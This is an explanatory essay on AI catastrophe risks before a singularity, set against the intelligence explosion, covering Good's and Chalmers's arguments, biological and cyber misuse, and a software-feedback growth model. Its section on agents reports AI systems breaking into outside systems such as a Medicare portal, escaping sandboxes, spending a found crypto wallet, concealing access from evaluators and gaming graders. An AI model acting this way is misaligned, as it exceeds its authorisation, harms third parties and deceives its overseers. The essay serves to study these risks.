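# AI Catastrophe Before the Singularity and the Intelligence Explosion as Distinct Risks

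## What the two terms mean and where they came from

An early AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI), or by people using it, while human researchers still do most of the work of improving AI. Some writers call it a pre-Singularity catastrophe. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens because AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Many people who study AI risk treat these as separate dangers with different causes, warning times and remedies, while others think separating them is misleading.

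Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus and plan its release, and several million people die. The system only has to supply expertise that the attackers lack, and need not be smarter than people in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar danger that involves no self-improving machine. Better home laboratory tools, he suggests, might make it easy for anyone with basic training in biology to kill millions. An accident could do as much harm, for instance if the software that ran several countries' power grids failed in midwinter.

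Suppose instead that a laboratory hands its research over to its AI systems. Each system is better at AI research than the one before, and the laboratory makes several years of progress in a few months. Nobody has been harmed by then. The laboratory may have a system that can cure most diseases or one that it cannot control, and its staff may not know which.

An AI catastrophe is by definition a bad outcome, while an intelligence explosion is a process that might end well or badly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, AI that could stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. That could bring much longer healthy lives and great wealth, but also the risk that AI takes over. I. J. Good, the British statistician who named the intelligence explosion, had written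 by 1959 that the process could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

The probability of an intelligence explosion is therefore different from the probability that one causes harm. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an early AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance of an intelligence explosion at 40%. If only one explosion in four would end in disaster, the chance of a disaster by that route is 40% × 25%, or 10%, the same as the chance of an early catastrophe. The fair comparison is between an early catastrophe and the particular harms that an explosion could produce, such as a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every intellectual task) with goals that nobody intended.

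### Good's argument

The best-known statement of the idea is a short passage in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

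Whether the explosion turns out well depends on that proviso, but people often omit it when they quote the passage. Good did not dwell on it either. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so in his view delay was dangerous too. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) worried about rivalry between machines and thought it desirable to eventually have only one, under United Nations control.

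The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) brought the word "Singularity" to a wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He meant the moment when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, after which existing models of the future no longer apply. Other writers used the word more loosely. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, sorted the uses into three schools: accelerating change, an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion. One can occur without the others. For example, technology might accelerate for a century without any machine designing its successor. "Takeoff", a newer word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, also has competing definitions.

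### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Good moved from one clever machine to an explosion in a couple of sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the step that fails. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

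1. Before long, absent defeaters, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thought that years would not be an unreasonable guess for the later steps. AI could therefore improve much more slowly than in the laboratory example and still meet the argument's time limits.

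Chalmers gave two reasons for the first step. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster. The second step depends on how people build AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, then improving the method should yield AI+. This doesn't hold for methods such as brain simulation, because a more accurate simulation copies the human brain more closely without being more intelligent.

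The third step contains Good's idea and depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations (1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107). But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious potential flaw in the argument, but doubted that they would set in early, because small differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disagrees, arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions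 about growth.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational, as when people decide not to build AI+, or ban it, or when the AI+ sees no advantage in creating a successor. Others are situational, such as resource shortages and disasters. Chalmers gives global warfare and a nanotechnological accident as examples of disasters, and briefly adds that artificial systems might themselves cause such disasters. A catastrophe that human-level AI caused before AI+ existed would therefore count as a defeater, because it would prevent the explosion or at least delay it.

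This remark is an early example of treating an AI-caused catastrophe and the explosion as separate events, one of which can happen instead of the other. Chalmers made it only in passing, and he thought motivational defeaters were the more likely kind. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) had already drawn part of the contrast by calling the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. But the catastrophe he discussed most in that talk was nuclear war between states, which did not involve AI as a cause.

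The qualification also means that a reader can accept all three steps of the argument and still expect a disaster before superintelligence. In a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and suggested that humanity may destroy itself first through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered, "Perhaps so, perhaps not," and was content with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if nothing of the kind intervenes.

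### Size, intent and power

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, gave a rough idea of how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. An event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, and one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion would not. The institute saw no need to set an exact threshold between these levels. The virus attack described above falls between them, towards the upper end.

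Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Bostrom illustrates the stakes with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. The first war would still be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

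An existential catastrophe also does not have to kill anybody at the moment it happens. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and the last humans die. They place the existential catastrophe at the start of the regime, since nothing after that point could have restored humanity's prospects.

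How much this boundary matters depends on whether civilisation would recover from a disaster that left survivors. If recovery is almost certain, someone who cares mainly about the distant future has reason to worry far more about extinction than about an attack that kills millions. But Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, suggests that a severe enough catastrophe might put civilisation on a worse long-term course even if people survived.

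Misuse and misalignment differ in who intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to do harm, against its developer's intent. The virus attack is an example. In misalignment, the AI itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that pass human checks although it knows they are wrong. Many writers use "misaligned" more broadly, for any AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Accidents like the power grid failure may involve neither misuse nor misalignment.

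Reducing misalignment can make misuse worse, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is also a better tool for a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Either misuse or misalignment could cause an early catastrophe or make an intelligence explosion dangerous. For example, someone could misuse an explosion by building what Chalmers calls a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to value first the destruction of the planet and second the creation of ever more intelligent systems with the same values until the planet is destroyed. An AI could also act against its developers' wishes well before it could do their research for them.

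A decisive strategic advantage is a position of superiority that lets its holder dominate the world. The laboratory in the second example would have one if it ended its few months with weapons that no alliance of states could resist. The advantage depends on how strong everyone else is. The entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, notes that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be harder than destruction, since a state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to kill hundreds of millions of people and still have no prospect of ruling the world.

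### Why the explosion dominated the early debate

Until about 2015, most writing on AI as a threat to humanity was about the intelligence explosion or its results. Almost all the entries in Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs from 1863 to 1993, are about machines that surpass their makers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) still framed the subject as a fairly rapid chain of events from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

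The AI of the time largely explains this. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, described existing systems as narrow ones that played chess, *Jeopardy!* or Atari games. Median expert estimates put general AI, able to do most of what people can, at around 2050. A chess program could not help anyone kill millions of people, so writers who feared AI had to explain how such limited systems could become dangerous, and Good's argument was the explanation available. It also led directly to extinction, the outcome Bostrom and others considered most important.

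Krakovna's essay on what general AI could do to people without an intelligence explosion was a sign that the debate was widening. But the older view has persisted. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) critiques two prominent works from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and finds that both still rely on the same chain, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment.

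## How AI could cause a catastrophe before any takeoff

While people still do most AI research, AI could cause a global disaster in at least four ways. Attackers could use AI to make biological or cyber weapons. AI could fail while it controls infrastructure or weapons. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, could go beyond their instructions. AI could also help turn a crisis between states into a war. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified AI disasters by how capable the AI would have to be, and they put several similar cases at the lowest level, narrow AI.

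### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

People who want to kill many others but lack the training to carry out a biological attack could use an AI model to learn the science and work out why their experiments fail. If they made a pathogen and released it, the people they infected would spread it further. But they would first have to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and do laboratory work that is hard to learn from text. They could fail at any of these stages, and their purchases might alert the authorities.

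Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that AI raises the risk of an attack largely by increasing the number of people who could carry one out. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. If each had a one in ten million chance of launching an attack in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 0.3%. If AI raised their number to 3 million, the yearly risk would be about 26%. This calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as trained biologists. It also assumes that AI can give them the ability, which several recent studies have tried to measure.

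The models do very well on written tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Novices can use much of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested people without training on eight sets of biology problems, which they worked on at a computer for up to 13 hours in the longest case. Those who could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't making full use of the models'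 abilities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus, using a harmless one as a stand-in. About half could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

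So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or find their own suppliers. But much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

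Together, the studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the manual skill. An attacker who already has some laboratory training might therefore gain more than a novice. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which group AI helps more. They also describe a study in which models without safeguards gave novices substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble acquiring a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help.

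A cyber attack could cause harm on this scale if it disabled something people need to stay alive. AI can help attackers find a weakness in widely used software, write a program to exploit it, enter the networks of power companies or hospitals, and shut down or damage their systems. The harm spreads when many organisations run the same software, or when the attackers' program copies itself from one network to the next. Defenders can repair the weakness, disconnect machines and restore data from backups, so attackers would have to keep essential services down for a long time to kill many people.

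Tests of cyber ability suggest rapid but uneven progress. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers planted in real software. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from a tenth in early 2024. Yet Bengio and colleagues mention a system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school contest but could not solve any problems in a professional one.

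Attackers already use these abilities. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish, partly because AI systems lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. Within months, OpenAI's agents were breaking into outside systems without anyone telling them to.

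It is harder to tell how much damage AI has added. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, rose by 87% in a year, but Bengio and colleagues think AI played only a limited part. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first. However, a hospital or power company has to check that a new security tool is reliable before installing it, while an attacker whose tool fails can try again.

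### Failures in infrastructure and weapons

A disaster could also happen without anyone intending harm. For example, an organisation might give an AI system control of something essential, such as a power grid. The system meets conditions unlike those in its training and takes a wrong action faster than its operators can react. Hospitals, water pumps and fuel supplies that need electricity then fail too. The system doesn't have to be very capable, because the danger depends more on how much control people have given it and whether they can take it back in time.

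Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems had generally become more reliable, but that no combination of methods ensures they are reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they describe, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and because they act directly, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. An attacker can also cause a failure by hiding instructions in a web page or database that an agent reads.

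For a failure to become a global disaster, many systems would have to fail at about the same time. Suppose ten countries each run their power grid with an AI system that has a 1% chance of a severe failure in any winter. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail in the same winter is 0.01^10, which is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and a single flaw in it causes the failures, the chance could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail together, but add that there is little evidence of this so far from deployed systems. At the time, most deployed agents wrote software or operated computers for people. If operators introduce AI gradually and keep manual controls, they are more likely to find a shared flaw before every grid depends on it.

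Military competition discourages caution, because a military that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such pressure could lead to automated warfare, in which accidents escalate before anyone can intervene. They also cite Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show that organisations with many experts can still suffer disasters. One faulty weapon would probably kill people in one place. To kill millions, the fault would have to affect a whole arsenal or lead an enemy to retaliate.

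### Agents acting outside their instructions

A developer or user gives an agent an ordinary task, such as looking up a statistic. The agent runs into an obstacle, such as a page that requires permission, and finds a way around it. This takes persistence and some skill at hacking. The damage can spread quickly because a developer may run thousands of copies of an agent, all with the same tendency. The developer controls the computers the copies run on, so it can stop them once somebody notices.

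Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June. OpenAI generally discovered or disclosed them only months later.

OpenAI had added four of the cases that week, all from June, and rated two of them as critical. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had questioned more than once in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In the other, an agent that was supposed to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system and changed it. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), the agent kept its access after its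 changes had been undone, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators what it had done.

The remaining two cases were less serious. One agent found a cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay for something it needed for a test, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". The other used outside services to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated, and kept developing this method after it had finished its task.

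The breach in Australia caused the most public alarm. On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs, but did not email the Australian agency in charge until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later.

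The direct effects were small. The portal held national totals for health care use and no individual patients' medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of some program files and created a small test file, and that there was no sign that it had deleted data or kept access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the situation "obviously unacceptable", and the government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

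Fortune (2026) described even smaller traces of OpenAI's agents: about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki run by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. The best-known case was more serious. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, after other agents had escaped from test environments and tampered with OpenAI's own systems. Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents.

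Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believed had happened in real use. Of the 24 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Companies that publish more will look worse in such a list, so it can't show whose agents misbehave most often.

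In most of these cases the agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, with little sign that they wanted power or meant harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in a September essay that training may have caused some of this behaviour. When an automated grader misses an agent's cheating, it rewards the agent, which makes cheating more likely. The October case supports the worry about graders, because the model that tried to upload fraudulent reports was itself a grader.

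For the risk of an early catastrophe, the delays in detection matter more than the damage. An agent got into a government system in June, and the government found out in September. An agent that attacked a hospital network or a chemical plant with the same skill and persistence could have killed people long before anyone knew an agent was responsible. Still, breaking into a statistics portal is far from causing a global disaster, and even further from AI systems taking power or people gradually losing control to them. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring, so it can at least correct some of these failures after they happen.

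### AI-aided escalation to war

AI could also contribute to a war between states that neither side planned. During a crisis, a warning system might wrongly report an attack, or an analysis tool might make a commander too confident in a guess about the enemy's plans. If one side has automated part of its response, the other has less time to check what is happening and may strike first. Retaliation and alliances would then spread the war, and nuclear weapons could make it a global catastrophe within hours.

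AI can play this part without being exceptionally capable. Leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates, and Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust answers that sound confident. These findings come from ordinary uses. They may not carry over to military staff, who train to question their sources, but a commander with ten minutes to decide has little opportunity to do so.

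Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the risk of automating nuclear launches with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. US warships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a war had begun. It carried a nuclear torpedo that the captain and the political officer could launch together, and both agreed to do so. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. An automated system with the same information might have launched the torpedo.

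Arkhipov's example supports keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, but it doesn't show that AI makes war more likely overall. The two officers who agreed to launch were human, and better information could have shown them that no war had started. AI might prevent some false alarms and cause others. The danger is greatest where states use AI to shorten the time for a decision, because a person like Arkhipov needs time to object.

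The agent incidents also raise the possibility that a state could mistake an AI agent's intrusion for an attack by a government. Australia is an ally of the United States, and OpenAI told it, though late, who was responsible. A hostile state might reasonably make that mistake if an agent broke into its military network during a crisis. States might also go to war over the prospect of superintelligence, but they would do so because they expected an intelligence explosion.

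### What would turn a serious event into a global one

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The harm ended there because a chemical does not reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, by contrast, infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. An attacker with a contagious pathogen needs to succeed only once, because the harm then grows without further effort. Computer programs that copy themselves can spread even faster, but they kill people only indirectly.

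The risk also depends on how many people have access, and at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Companies can watch for misuse on their own services, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and users can remove its safeguards. Specialised AI tools for biology are often open too. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

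Defences can make up for some of this. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks, clean indoor air and stock medicines that work against many viruses. These measures help whether or not the attackers used AI. But they are stronger in some places than others, and an attacker can choose the weakest. The agent that breached Australia's portal had no reason to seek out a particularly vulnerable country, yet Australia's systems failed to detect the breach.

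Connections between systems can turn one failure into several. A long power cut in winter stops heating, water and hospital equipment together, and a pandemic can keep grid repair engineers at home. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people without these knock-on failures. A cyber attack, a software failure or a misbehaving agent would probably have to shut down essential services in several countries for weeks to kill as many.

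### Could these routes cause human extinction?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. In a world of 8 billion, a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive, and one that killed 99.99% would still leave 800,000. The Black Death killed an estimated 200 million people, which Hendrycks and colleagues equate to 4 billion today, and humanity recovered. Survivors could also live in different places and depend on different technologies, so that a power grid failure, for example, would do the least harm to farmers who have never had grid power.

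A pathogen that kills quickly gives its victims less time to infect others. Some people are likely to be resistant, and others would avoid contact once they knew of the danger. A nuclear war would do its worst damage in the countries that fought it, though its effects on climate and food could reach much further. Almost nobody who starts a war or an attack wants to die along with everyone else, so few people would try to cause extinction.

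One reply is that engineered pathogens need not have the limits of natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people could design a pathogen to be both more lethal and more contagious. They also argue that attackers have an advantage because a disease can spread around the world before an effective defence is ready. An attacker might also release several pathogens at once. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups do want to end the world, even if such groups are rare.

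Current evidence supports this reply only to a limited extent. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria, not people. Most novices in the laboratory trial could not complete the steps for making a known, harmless virus, and designing a new one that could kill everyone would be far harder. An AI that could do this reliably might well be able to do much of AI research too, in which case an intelligence explosion might already be near.

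A stronger reply is that a disaster with many survivors would still be an existential catastrophe if they never rebuilt an advanced civilisation. Several disasters might also follow one another, for instance if a war destroyed health services just before a pandemic. Nobody has good evidence about how likely recovery would be after such a collapse.

Extinction through any one of these routes therefore looks unlikely, though an engineered pandemic is probably the most plausible exception. A disaster that killed tens of millions of people is much easier to imagine, and would not require an AI far more capable than existing ones.

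### What the four routes have in common

In these disasters, people are still the main actors or could still step in. An attacker has to decide to make a weapon, a company has to put AI in charge of a grid, and a government has to decide how much of its nuclear response to automate. An AI agent can act without anyone's approval, but the people who run it can still shut it down. They may not have long to do so, because once a pathogen is spreading, switching off the AI that helped make it won't stop the outbreak.

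AI development does not depend on how any of these events turns out. Whether a pandemic happens or is prevented doesn't change how good AI models are at AI research. A disaster might lead governments to halt that research, or it might leave the laboratories untouched. The danger also doesn't depend on further progress in AI. Even if developers never released a better model than those of late 2026, someone could still misuse the existing ones in twenty years.

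## How an intelligence explosion would work and what the measurements show

Unlike an early AI catastrophe, an intelligence explosion depends on further progress in AI. To improve a model today, researchers think of a change to its training, write the code, test the change on a small model, study the results and decide what to try next. If AI systems could do all of this, a company could run thousands of them at once. Any improvement they found would make the company's AI better at research or cheaper to run, so the company would have better or more researchers for the next round. Progress would speed up if each round added research ability faster than the remaining problems got harder.

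Parts of this process already exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model, given a fairly vague prompt, handled the later stages of another's training. But a smaller model is usually worse at research than the one that trained it, so this case does not speed up the next round.

People often call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), some use the term for any help that AI gives in making better AI. Others reserve it for AI that works without people, or for progress that is faster than exponential. Two people can therefore agree on what is happening in a laboratory but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

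### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could improve software, including the algorithms and data that developers use to train models. It could design better chips, so the same money buys more computing power. With the help of robots, it could also build and run more chip factories.

The software loop is the quickest. A company can use a better algorithm as soon as its AI has tested it, or after the next training run, which may take months. A new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. The debate about a sudden explosion is therefore mostly about software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while hardware stayed fixed. This matters for policy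 because many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, and a software explosion would not need new ones.

In practice, the amount of hardware would keep growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a further loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies, and cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. These slower loops make an explosion more likely than software alone would, but they also leave more time to notice it.

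### A simple model of the software loop

Economists use a short equation to work out whether the software loop would speed up or run down. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

dS/dt = k L^λ S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

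The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same results.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by about 29% each time the software becomes twice as good.

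While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The following illustrative values assume that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

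| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 42 months |

With r at 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and an infinite number of them would take only about 45 months. Real software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware, so r would have to fall before then. With r at 0.8, progress slows, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in three and a half years. Whether r is above 1 matters a great deal in the long run, but a value slightly above 1 doesn't produce a sudden jump.

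The pace also depends on λ. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last when λ is 1, and 76% as long when λ is 0.6. Forethought ignores the losses from duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1, so its examples speed up more quickly than those in the table. In one, the first doubling takes a month and the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

The initial speed also matters, and it depends little on r. Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and before long millions. When AI became able to do all the research, the amount of labour would jump, and software that had been doubling every six months might start doubling every month or two. Even if r were only 0.7, software that started out doubling every month would be about 30 times better within a year. A company could therefore see a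 year of alarmingly fast progress without any lasting acceleration.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over the work. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the benefit of the extra labour must have just offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if software doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5.

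The research group Epoch AI did this calculation for image recognition, measuring labour by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought roughly adjusted these figures for gains they leave out, such as new abilities, and estimated r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

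It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The lower range includes both a clear explosion and a clear slowdown. The inputs are also weak, since a count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are, and the image recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, not to run it.

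Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By their calculation, AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has made research about 9% more productive since companies launched AI agents that write code.

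The current loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and their result depends on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may be inaccurate. They also find that the benefit per point has been rising. If it kept rising, the loop could cross the threshold without any change that outsiders would notice.

### What could slow the loop

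AIs doing research would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments as before. In the model, λ would then be low and might keep falling.

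Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI could choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Nobody knows how far labour can replace experimental computing, and one attempt to measure this, which Cunningham and colleagues review, was inconclusive.

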